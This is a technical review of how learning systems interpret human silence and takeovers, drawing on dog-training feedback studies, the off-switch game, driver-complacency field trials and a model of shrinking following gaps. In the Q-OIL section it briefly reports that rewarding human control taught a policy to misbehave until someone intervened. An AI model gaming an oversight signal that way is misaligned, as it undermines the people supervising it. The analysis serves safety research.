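|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewards | Usually punishes | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually rewards | Usually silent | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually punishes | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 |

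In more than half of the sessions, silence meant that the dog had gone the wrong way, and in six it meant approval. Dog trainers often learn to reward and not to punish, which helps explain the large number in the second row. *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, also reports a study that recruited paid online workers instead. Of its 519 sessions, 446 were balanced, 59 were reward-focused and 4 were punishment-focused.

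Supervising a car resembles the punishment-focused habit because drivers can correct the car with the steering wheel and brake pedal but can't praise it. Hardly anyone chose that habit when they had an alternative. So if a driver's silence tends to mean approval, this is mainly because the controls offer no other way to express it, not because people naturally approve by doing nothing.

Loftin and colleagues describe each trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ after judging a move right, and stays silent with probability μ₋ after judging it wrong. Then

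P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋,

P(silence | wrong move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

For a reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence follows 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones, so it divides the odds that the move was right by about six. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two values of μ swapped, silence multiplies those odds by about six. An operator who can only take over has μ₊ = 1, and the model reduces to the earlier calculation, with c = (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) and f = ε(1 − μ₋).

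Their first algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), needs to be given the trainer's habit. A second version, I-SABL, infers it. Where rewards and punishments have already settled which move is right, the algorithm can check how often this trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves, and it then applies the result to silences elsewhere. In practice it estimates the habit and the intended behaviour together. It picks, for each position of the rat, the move with the highest value of

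α(rewards − punishments) + β(silences),

where α and β are weights computed from the whole session. The weight β is positive if this trainer's silences tend to follow right moves and negative if they tend to follow wrong ones.

Forty-three people, all from dog-training forums, took part in a comparison of I-SABL with a version of SABL that assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. Twenty-six of them finished training at least one dog. The dog learned every correct move in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and in 23% with SABL. Most trainers in this small study were reward-focused, so the gain came largely from treating silence as criticism.

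Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, also tested what happens when the learner has the habit wrong. A simulated trainer had one of 192 possible behaviours in mind for a program moving around a grid, and the researchers counted the steps until the learner identified it:

| Simulated trainer | Habit known | Habit inferred | Silence ignored | Opposite habit assumed |
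|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | Usually failed |

A learner that ignored silence learned two to four times more slowly than one that knew the operator's habit, but it still learned the behaviour. A learner that gave silence the opposite meaning usually never did. That error is worse than overrating an inattentive driver's silence, which is still weak evidence of approval. Even so, the comparison suggests that ignoring silence is safer than misreading it when the operator's habit is in doubt.

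Unlike the simulated trainers, real trainers sometimes changed their habits. In the first study, about 15% of sessions ended with a different habit from the one they began with. One participant rewarded every correct response at first but only a random selection later, so silence stopped suggesting an error and became neutral. The model has no term for such changes, which Loftin and colleagues list among its limitations.

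The operator's habit is also harder to infer from a takeover log. Repeated takeovers can show that a behaviour is unacceptable, and the times the operator let it pass then give a rough idea of how often the operator catches it. But no signal marks a behaviour as right, and a fault the operator never notices produces no takeovers to infer from.

### What Pac-Man teachers meant by silence

Cederborg and colleagues asked more directly which reading of silence works best. Twenty-six volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man, in which a player collects food in a maze and avoids a ghost. The volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and on average they pressed neither about 30% of the time. A learning program then played 1,000 games using their judgements, and its average score measured how useful the judgements were. Everyone judged the same recorded actions,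 so differences in the score could not come from some volunteers having seen better games.

At first the instructions did not specify what silence meant. Later, half of the volunteers were told that the program would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged the same games again, mirrored so that the volunteers would not recognise them.

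With the open instructions, the program averaged 462 points on one maze and 413 on another, compared with 426 and 354 without any teacher. When people believed that silence would count as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371. When they believed it would count as disapproval, the scores barely changed, at 459 and 410. Agreeing in advance on what silence means can therefore make people's judgements less useful, as it did here when the agreed meaning was approval.

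The researchers then took the judgements made under the open instructions and varied only how the program treated silence. Counting silence as "good" gave the best results, even for people who had been told that it would count as criticism. This looks like strong support for reading silence as approval.

A control test weakens that conclusion. Cederborg and colleagues also gave the program data with every action labelled good, and data with every action labelled bad. The uniformly good labels worked significantly better, because the recorded players were much better than chance. Reading silence as approval may therefore have worked because most of the actions were already good. In the earlier calculation, this means the benefit could come from the confidence before the silence rather than the silence itself. A fleet whose vehicles mostly drive well could get good results from silence for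 the same reason, and those results would be little evidence about its few bad habits.

### The argument that silence is a choice

Learning from silence can still be justified in principle, because an operator who could have stopped the machine and did not has made a choice, and choices are evidence of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this argument its simplest mathematical form. A robot is considering an action with value U to a person, but it does not know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait for the person to switch it off or let it proceed.

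A rational person who knows U lets the robot proceed only if U is not negative. The robot can therefore treat being left on as proof that the action is not harmful, and waiting is never worse than its alternatives. Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9 on average, because the person blocks the action when U is −5.

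This person has c = 1 and f = 0, so the odds after a silence are infinite. With c = 0.30 and f = 0.01, waiting is still worth 0.54, so it makes sense for the robot to let an inattentive person interrupt it. But the robot can no longer conclude much from silence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The toddler could hardly tell what was wrong with the car's driving, and they consider it irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

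Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to many kinds of human behaviour, including doing nothing. They treat each behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the learner may have to guess. With an off switch, the options are to press it or to leave it alone. Pressing it means that the robot stays where it is for the rest of the run, and leaving it alone means that the robot continues as planned. The probability of doing nothing is then

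exp(β r_go) / [exp(β r_go) + exp(β r_stop)],

where r_go and r_stop are the rewards of continuing and stopping, and β is higher for a more rational person. This formula lets a learner update its beliefs about the reward after each silence. Jeon and colleagues also show how to combine many observations by multiplying their probabilities, on the condition that they are independent given the reward. Ten silences on the same drive break that condition.

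What silence shows depends on the driver's other options. If the only alternative was to leave the car standing between two rows of parked cars, silence at 1.2 metres shows only that a tight pass was better than stopping there. It is no evidence that 1.2 metres is as good as 1.5. If the driver could also have nudged the wheel, silence is more informative. For a driver who is not looking, doing nothing is the only option, so the formula gives silence a probability of 1 whatever the rewards are, and the learner should not change its beliefs. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may guess the set of options wrongly, and that a wrong model of the person can make adaptation do more harm than good.

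The formula's treatment of mistakes is also questionable. It keeps the catch rate above 0.5 whenever stopping is the better option, and it makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. At β = 1, a person fails to stop the robot 27% of the time if stopping is better by 1 unit of reward, but only 0.7% of the time if it is better by 5. This is plausible for someone who watches and weighs the options, but a driver reading a message may miss a near-collision as easily as a slightly tight pass. The learner would treat silence during the near-collision as especially strong evidence that nothing was wrong.

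Even a fully rational person may approve something harmful for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example in which an assistant proposes to run a program that deletes some files. The user knows the computer's operating system version, and the assistant knows which version the program suits. On the newer system, the program is equally likely to be suitable, which is worth +5, or unsuitable, which is worth −1. If the assistant always asks, a user with the newer system does best by always saying yes, and half of these approvals are for a program that does slight harm. Similarly, a driver may accept a gap because the car's far side is hard to see from the driver's seat.

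Garber and colleagues add that the original result requires feedback to take no effort. Taking the wheel requires some effort, which adds up over a long shift. So the argument supports reading silence as approval from an operator who is watching, sees what matters, can intervene easily and has time to do so. Measurements of operators' behaviour provide mixed evidence on whether they meet these conditions.

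### When preferences and mistakes fit the same log

A learner that looks for the combination of preferences and lapses that best explains an operator's log may not find a single answer. Suppose a driver takes over on 3 of 100 passes with a gap of 1.2 metres. The driver may find that gap acceptable and have taken over unnecessarily 3% of the time, or find it unacceptable and have caught only 3% of the passes. Both explanations predict the same takeover rate, so another thousand passes would give a more precise percentage without favouring either.

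*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem extends to all behaviour. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and lapse. The observed behaviour is π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is. This holds even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

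When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not help to infer what a person wants from their behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner (how the person chooses actions) and a reward (what the person wants). One of the simplest pairs describes a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, and another describes a person who wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is longer than either of these because it has to specify each human bias in detail. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a realistic account, which could describe a driver as wanting to crash and consistently failing, also adds very little length.

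The proof leaves open the possibility of learning what people want. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants and errors are plausible that do not come from observation alone. Some are easy to supply for road vehicles, such as the assumption that drivers do not want to hit parked cars. That assumption rules out the absurd accounts, but it does not distinguish a driver who is content with 1.2 metres from one who has stopped watching, since both are plausible.

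Independent knowledge of the planner would settle this. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) starts from the premise that knowing a person's behaviour and irrationality is enough to deduce their preferences. For a supervised car, the most useful knowledge of this kind is the catch rate, provided engineers measure it without relying on the takeovers they are trying to interpret. In the example of 3 takeovers in 100 passes, a measured catch rate of 0.9 for passes of this kind would almost rule out the second explanation. An independent record of whether the gap was safe would also help, because it provides evidence about the behaviour that does not depend on the driver's judgement.

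Another possibility is to look at how the person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand who stays in the game against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. She makes the same move either way, but the steps of her reasoning would reveal her motive. The nearest equivalent for a driver is a record of where they were looking. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this approach works only if the internal signals mean what they appear to mean, and a driver with both eyes on the road may still not have registered the gap.

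## When do operators take over, and does this change with familiarity?

Real supervisors seem to judge behavior over a period longer than a single action. Algorithms that learn from takeovers often assume instead that operators judge each action as it happens, as the simulated expert did in the RLIF experiments.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely as each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks that involved picking up, placing or fitting objects. A human was in control for about 40,000 of the about 200,000 time steps in the 24 training runs. The researchers also trained a strong policy and its value function V* for each task to score every state and action in the recordings.

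By these scores, the robot's actions were about as close to the best available action in states where people took over as in states where they did not. The difference lay in the steps before. Ahead of a takeover the value had often levelled off or fallen, which means that the robot had stopped getting closer to finishing its task. Teegavarapu and colleagues turn this into a model of the operator:

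P(takeover at step t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The model looks back k steps. If the value has risen by less than the threshold δ, the operator takes over with probability α, and otherwise with the lower probability β. The researchers chose a single k and δ for all the people and tasks, then compared the model's predictions on held-out human data with those of two simpler ones:

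| Assumed trigger | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| A poor single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Stalled progress is the best predictor of takeovers, although more than four in five of the takeovers it predicts do not happen. The participants' job was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so they would naturally watch for stalls. This study procedure may explain part of the predictor's advantage.

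The model worked better as a substitute for people in tests of learning algorithms. Four real supervisors trained robots with six algorithms on two tasks, and the progress model reproduced the exact order of the algorithms' final success. The model based on single poor actions did not, and it overrated HG-DAgger. RLIF failed to learn within the training budget under real supervisors. Six algorithms on two tasks is a small test, but it gives some reason to doubt results that depend on simulated experts who judge one action at a time.

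### Speed, comfort and safety

An operator who watches for progress may have little reason to interrupt a tight pass. When a task rewards only reaching the goal, V* is roughly γ^d, where d is the number of steps left. With γ at 0.99, a car 100 steps from its destination has a value of 0.37, which rises to 0.45 after 20 more steps towards it. The gain is the same whether the car passed a parked car at 1.2 metres or at 1.5, so the model gives both passes the same low probability of a takeover. A car that stopped to wait for a wider gap would gain no value while it waited, and would be more likely to provoke a takeover.

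Silence from such an operator shows satisfaction with the car's speed more than with its safety. The takeovers are also misleading, because learning from some would penalise caution. How far this applies on a road is uncertain, because the simulated arm put nobody in danger, and drivers presumably also react to hazards that do not slow the car.

Drivers' explanations suggest that comfort plays a large part. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked 17 commuters from the carmaker Porsche why they took over each time from a system that controlled the car's speed. The most common reason was that the driver preferred to drive differently while the system was operating in conditions it was designed for. Other reasons were that the car was leaving those conditions or had sensed something incorrectly. Drivers also differed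 considerably in how they took over.

Schwager and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 739 takeovers by eight Cadillac drivers and eight Tesla drivers. A clustering algorithm sorted the takeovers into four types: normal, braking, accelerating and evasive. An accelerating takeover suggests that the driver found the car too slow, and an evasive one that the driver saw danger. RLIF would give both the same penalty of −1.

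Takeovers for comfort raise f, the rate at which operators interrupt acceptable behaviour. If a driver interrupts 20% of acceptable passes and 30% of unacceptable ones, a takeover lowers the learner's confidence that the pass was acceptable only from 90% to 86%. With f at 1%, as in the earlier calculation, confidence fell to 23%. A takeover is therefore strong evidence about safety only if the operator seldom takes over for other reasons.

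People also act less expertly after taking over than many methods assume. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the task would take after each human action, relative to the best action in the same state. On average, it would take 3.16 times as long during takeovers and 1.91 times as long in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the human took control.

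Their learning method, also called Q-OIL, therefore treats a takeover as a hint about what to try. It keeps two value functions. One learns from the task reward alone, and the other, which guides the policy, aims for

r + b·1[takeover] + γ Q_task(s′, a′),

where r is the task reward, b is a small bonus for steps under human control, and Q_task is the first value function. Peng and colleagues had found that rewarding human control taught a policy to misbehave until someone took over. Q-OIL avoids this because the bonus never enters Q_task, so it cannot spread back to the steps that provoked the takeover. Silent steps earn the task reward and nothing more. In tests in simulation and on real robots, success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods, with about 30% less human effort. The bonus loses influence as takeovers become rarer, which is useful if the robot has improved. If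 the operator has merely stopped watching, the robot loses that guidance too early, but it does not receive approval in its place.

### Novices step in early and experts wait

Operators also differ in how long they let a problem continue. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same four recorded missions, each with a planned failure, and could step in once per mission by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to.

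The 11 novices took over significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate participants and the 5 experienced ones. Novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall. People who knew robots better gave it time to free itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot "sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time". Waiting seems to have helped. When the researchers ran the simulation forward from each takeover, the robot explored more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, although they were as confident in their decisions as the experienced participants.

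In one mission, the fault was not obvious because the robot kept moving. At a junction, it chose a long tunnel that it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. This fits the idea that people watch for a lack of progress, although here they were judging progress by visible movement, which is only a rough sign of it.

The study is exploratory because it included only five experts. Each person contributed four takeovers, but the statistical test appears to treat all 108 as independent, which makes the difference between groups look more certain than it is. The study also compares different people and does not follow anyone as they gain experience.

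If individual operators do become more patient, learning algorithms will misinterpret some of that patience. Expert Intervention Learning and Sirius use windows covering the 15 steps before a takeover, so they will miss more of the original mistakes and treat them as ordinary silence. Some problems will also clear up while operators wait, so takeovers will become less frequent even though operators are watching as closely as ever.

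### Reliable machines and inattentive people

Laboratory evidence that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability is constant goes back to aviation research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers simplified cockpit tasks on a computer. The volunteers had to keep a moving target centred and manage fuel by hand while an automated system detected and corrected engine faults. They also had to catch any faults it missed. For some volunteers the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low.

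Over four half-hour sessions, volunteers with constant automation caught roughly a third of the faults that the automation missed, while those with changing automation caught roughly four-fifths. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. It disappeared in a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task and people caught nearly all the faults. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having another task as well as on the automation's steadiness.

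This comes close to measuring the catch rate directly, because the experimenters knew when each fault occurred and could count the responses. Researchers who study drivers in the field rarely have that information. They measure attention by filming drivers' eyes and hands and recording what else the drivers are doing, but they seldom count takeovers.

The best-known field trials come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controls its speed and keeps it centred in its lane, but the driver must still supervise the system. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely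 they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

Drivers in this trial were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning, according to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). This much-quoted figure should be treated with caution. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed the same ten drivers and found an odds ratio of 17.4, but that was relative to manual driving in the last two weeks. Relative to Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, the odds ratio was 9.55 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 33). The share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

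*Rinse and repeat* added two more groups, of ten and nine drivers. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that each group spent on distractions such as handling a phone, using the car's controls or eating. Each cell shows the figure for weeks 1 and 2, then the figure for weeks 3 and 4. Adaptive cruise control manages speed and following distance but leaves the steering to the driver.

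| Group | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control only | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the 2021 drivers) | 12.1% → 16.8% | 7.6% → 9.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% → 9.6% | 14.7% → 16.3% | 7.4% → 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% → 18.7% | 18.7% → 17.9% | 31.8% → 33.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, rising from below the level in manual driving to above it. Group C drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, and this barely changed. They had the latest version of the software, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits. They also drove on motorways more than twice as much as either other group. The journal version (2025) suggests that frequent driving in conditions where the system works well may have led to inattention sooner.

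These percentages are based on very uneven amounts of data. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a combined one hour, those in group B for 0.6 hours, and those in group C for 7.9 hours. A few long meals or phone sessions could therefore account for much of the increase in groups A and B, and the overall increase in distraction in group A was not statistically significant. The trial is better evidence that drivers are often distracted with Pilot Assist than of how quickly distraction increases.

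*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control. If Autopilot sensed no force on the steering wheel for too long, it displayed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

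| Per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first message | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers triggered more first messages over the weeks but let fewer of them escalate. In the seconds around those first messages, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and glances away from the road rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers who took their hands off again after an alert did so about a second sooner. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could attend to other things before the system became a nuisance. Even so, four of the 14 drivers were locked out a total of 16 times, with one driver accounting for 12 of the lockouts.

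The recordings cover only about ten seconds on either side of each alert, so they do not show how attention changed over whole trips. Most alerts ended when the driver nudged the wheel, sometimes with a knee. Such a nudge satisfies the sensor without correcting the car's driving, so counting it as a takeover would be a mistake.

### Evidence that drivers stay engaged

Adaptive cruise control on its own has a better record in some studies. In the 2021 trial, drivers using it were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and sometimes less, even as the weeks passed. A driver who still has to steer has an obvious reason to keep looking at the road. But of the later groups, group B had about twice the odds of distraction with adaptive cruise control as in manual driving during the last two weeks, though that estimate comes from less than an hour of use. Group C showed no clear difference.

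A larger study by Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, addresses a weakness in most comparisons with manual driving. Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and they tend to do so on easy stretches, where they might have relaxed anyway. Cooper and colleagues gave 30 commuters a partially automated car for six to eight weeks and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Drivers looked more tired and fidgeted more with automation than when they chose to drive manually, but they looked just as tired and fidgeted just as much on the days when they were told not to use it, so the automation was probably not the cause. The only secondary activity that increased with automation was listening to the radio.

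Drivers in this study also used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving more demanding. This is sensible, but it means that the silent stretches in the log come disproportionately from easy conditions, where most behaviour is acceptable whether or not anyone is watching. A driver who switches the system off before heavy traffic may also leave a record that looks like a takeover, even though the controller did nothing wrong.

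However, among drivers who received any warnings about their hands or eyes, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks, as they did in the Tesla study. Cooper and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers relaxed with practice. Drivers did not change how much they used the automation or how soon they switched it back on.

Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, followed ten drivers in the Netherlands through a month of manual driving and then two months with automation available. They found no change over time in how much drivers turned their heads. This is weak evidence of steady attention, because the researchers had already tried to infer where drivers were looking from head position and found the method too unreliable. A driver can, for example, read a phone in their lap with little head movement.

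Stapel and colleagues also summarise an earlier trial in which 120 people drove partially automated cars for four weeks. They did other things 60% of the time whether or not the automation was on, and they responded to requests to hold the wheel as quickly at the end of the trial as at the beginning. An on-road test in the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found signs of a higher workload under partial automation than in manual driving, which may mean that drivers were paying more attention to their surroundings.

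Some groups of drivers therefore become less attentive as they grow familiar with a system, especially one that both steers and controls speed, but this does not hold for all drivers. It may depend on the system, the road, the training and the person. A fleet operator cannot assume that a particular driver's attention has or has not declined after a month.

None of these field trials reports how many takeovers each driver made each month or how many they should have made. Both numbers are needed to tell whether the catch rate changed.

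### Eyes on the road and no takeover

Attention is not a good substitute for the catch rate, because people who see a danger do not always act on it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes without trouble, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, and the automation did not respond.

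Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Explaining the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities beforehand did not prevent this. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers had come to expect the car to deal with the object, and so did not understand that they needed to act.

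A log of one of these crashes would show an attentive driver who left the controller alone until the moment of impact. Of the four steps to a takeover, the driver completed the first, looking, and probably the second, noticing, but did not decide to act in time. A camera pointed at the driver's face can help with looking and perhaps with noticing, but it would not have shown that these 21 drivers' silence was weak evidence of approval.

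The experiment was an unusually hard test, with a sudden hazard after half an hour of faultless driving, so the 28% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary drivers fail to act. But the experiment does show that a reliable machine can make drivers less likely to catch its failures without reducing their visual attention. This mistake is easier to make in the tight pass at 1.2 metres than with an obstacle in the lane, because the car will probably get through and the driver will feel that they were right to wait.

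### Is it wrong to watch a reliable machine less?

Calling inattentive operators complacent implies that they should have been watching more closely. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argue that a missed fault does not prove this. Operators have several things to watch, and a sensible operator checks each one about as often as its behaviour requires. A machine that rarely fails needs fewer checks, so even a sensible operator will occasionally miss something. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal operator would check and show that the real one checked less often.

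A simple model shows how much less an ideal operator might look. Suppose that each look at the machine costs an amount of effort k, that faults begin at a rate λ per second, and that each second a fault goes unnoticed costs h. An operator who looks every T seconds discovers a fault after T/2 seconds on average, so the cost per second is

k/T + λhT/2.

This is lowest when T = √(2k/λh). If the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer.

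If the interval between an operator's looks grows from one second to ten, and a tight pass lasts four seconds, the operator sees every tight pass at first but later looks during only 40% of them. The catch rate for tight passes then cannot exceed 0.4, even though the operator has followed the best possible schedule for the faults the model covers.

The objection is a good argument against blaming operators, and it applies to much of the field evidence, because studies that count glances away from the road rarely establish how many were safe. It is weaker for Pilot Assist and Autopilot, whose makers require continuous supervision because a failure may leave only seconds to respond. That makes h high, so the best interval is short. The objection also does not explain the result of Parasuraman and colleagues very well if the volunteers with steady automation missed faults they had the time and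 instructions to catch, though one could argue that their other two tasks deserved the attention.

An operator's silence gives a learner the same evidence whether the operator is sensible or negligent, as long as both have the same catch rate, say 0.4, and interrupt acceptable behaviour equally often. The best schedule also depends on the operator's estimate of λ, which is based on the machine's past behaviour. A controller that keeps learning can change between shifts, and an operator who looks every ten seconds may take a long time to notice that it has become worse.

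## How can missed takeovers narrow a safety margin?

An operator's lapses change a car's behaviour only through what the learner makes of them, and a small model shows one way this can happen. Its numbers are invented, and it describes no actual product. A car regularly comes up behind slower vehicles and has to choose a time gap m, the number of seconds it would take to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. A long gap makes the journey slower, at a cost of k for each second of gap. A short gap alarms the driver. A fully attentive and informed driver would take over in a fraction exp(−m/τ) of these encounters, where a larger τ means that the alarm fades more slowly as the gap grows. The actual driver has a catch rate of c, and every takeover costs the learner 1, as in RLIF. The learner looks for the gap with the lowest expected cost,

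km + c·exp(−m/τ).

Widening the gap slightly adds k per second to the first term and takes (c/τ)·exp(−m/τ) per second off the second. At the best gap, m*, these are equal, so

exp(−m*/τ) = kτ/c, and therefore m* = τ ln(c/(kτ)).

With k = 0.1 per second and τ = 0.5 seconds, the model gives these results:

| Catch rate | Chosen gap | Encounters that warranted a takeover | Recorded takeovers | Cost the learner sees | Cost if every due takeover counted |
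|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 s | 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 s | 10% | 5% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 s | 20% | 5% | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 s | 50% | 5% | 0.08 | 0.53 |

At 72 km/h, the gap shrinks from 30 metres to 7. Each time the catch rate halves, the gap shrinks by another 0.35 seconds, and at a catch rate of 0.05 or less, the gap with the lowest penalty is zero. The learner's score improves with each row of the table, while the penalty by an attentive driver's standard more than doubles.

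Recorded takeovers don't reveal the narrowing gap. Suppose the catch rate drops from 1 to 0.5 while the car still keeps a 1.50-second gap. Recorded takeovers fall from 5% to 2.5%. Further rounds of training then narrow the gap to 1.15 seconds, and recorded takeovers climb back to 5%. Someone reading the log would see what looks like a good month followed by a return to normal.

The exact return to 5% depends on the exponential curve. If an attentive driver would instead take over in a fraction 1/(1 + m)² of encounters, that fraction falls more slowly at long gaps than the exponential does. As the catch rate then drops from 1 to 0.25, the chosen gap shrinks from 1.71 to 0.71 seconds. Recorded takeovers fall from 14% to 9% of encounters, while the share of encounters that warranted a takeover rises from 14% to 34%. With a curve that falls faster than the exponential at long gaps, recorded takeovers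 would rise. Recorded takeovers can therefore rise or fall while the margin narrows.

### What the model leaves out

The gap shrinks because k rewards the car for going faster. If k is zero, the optimal gap is infinitely long for any catch rate above zero, and the car hangs back for ever. Many learners have a nonzero k, such as the small penalty for each time step in *GAINS*. This penalty is automatic, so it does not weaken when the operator gets bored on a long shift.

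Takeovers can also teach a controller to go faster. Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, trained a model to predict how a driver wants a car on cruise control to accelerate while overtaking. They studied one driver on a French motorway, who tended to press the accelerator when the car was close behind a slower vehicle and well below the driver's desired speed. RLIF would score such a moment as −1 and might teach the car to stay further back. Xu and colleagues instead train their model to copy the driver's acceleration. They also exclude every overtake in which the driver accepted what the cruise control did, because they consider only active use of the pedals to show what the driver wanted. Of 223 overtakes, 140 remained, including some from a trip with the cruise control switched off.

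If the driver's takeovers push the controller toward both speed and caution, the effect of missed takeovers depends on which kind is missed. When both kinds fall by half, the reductions cancel in the formula for m* and the gap stays at 1.50 seconds. The gap shrinks only if the driver still notices that the car is slow but is less likely to notice that it is close. That seems plausible for a driver looking at a phone, since a person can feel a lack of acceleration without looking up, but none of these studies measured it.

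Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, built a controller that stores a preferred following distance for each speed. A takeover with the accelerator shortens the stored distance, one with the brake lengthens it, and silence leaves it unchanged. The distance could still shrink over time if braking takeovers were missed and accelerating ones were not, so a fixed minimum matters. After every update, the controller's safety filter forces the time gap to stay between a preset minimum and maximum, because emergencies or a driver's mistakes could otherwise push it into an unreasonable range.

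A lower bound of one second on the gap would also limit the narrowing in the model. At catch rates of 0.25 and 0.1, the gap would stop at 1.0 seconds instead of shrinking to 0.80 and 0.35 seconds. The margin would still be a third smaller than the original, with no sign of the loss in the log.

Zhao and colleagues tested their controller on five people in five-minute sessions in a driving simulator. Drivers spent an average of 7.5% of the time on the pedals, compared with 20.3% under a conventional cruise control. The researchers took this as a sign of greater satisfaction, and they are probably right, since five minutes leaves little time for attention to lapse. But they measured only interruptions. The gaps that each driver ended up with would have helped to rule out inattention as the reason drivers intervened less.

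The model also assumes the same catch rate at every gap. But a near miss may make the operator more alert, and the tightest gaps are the hardest to overlook. Suppose the catch rate is exp(−m), where m is the gap in seconds. The driver then catches 22% of due takeovers at 1.5 seconds and approaches 100% as the gap approaches zero. The learner settles on a gap of 1.13 seconds, where the driver catches 32%. If the driver caught 32% at every gap, the learner would settle on 0.93 seconds. Extra alertness at small gaps therefore protects part of the margin, but it may not be dependable, because 28% of drivers in the test-track experiments hit an obstacle they were looking at.

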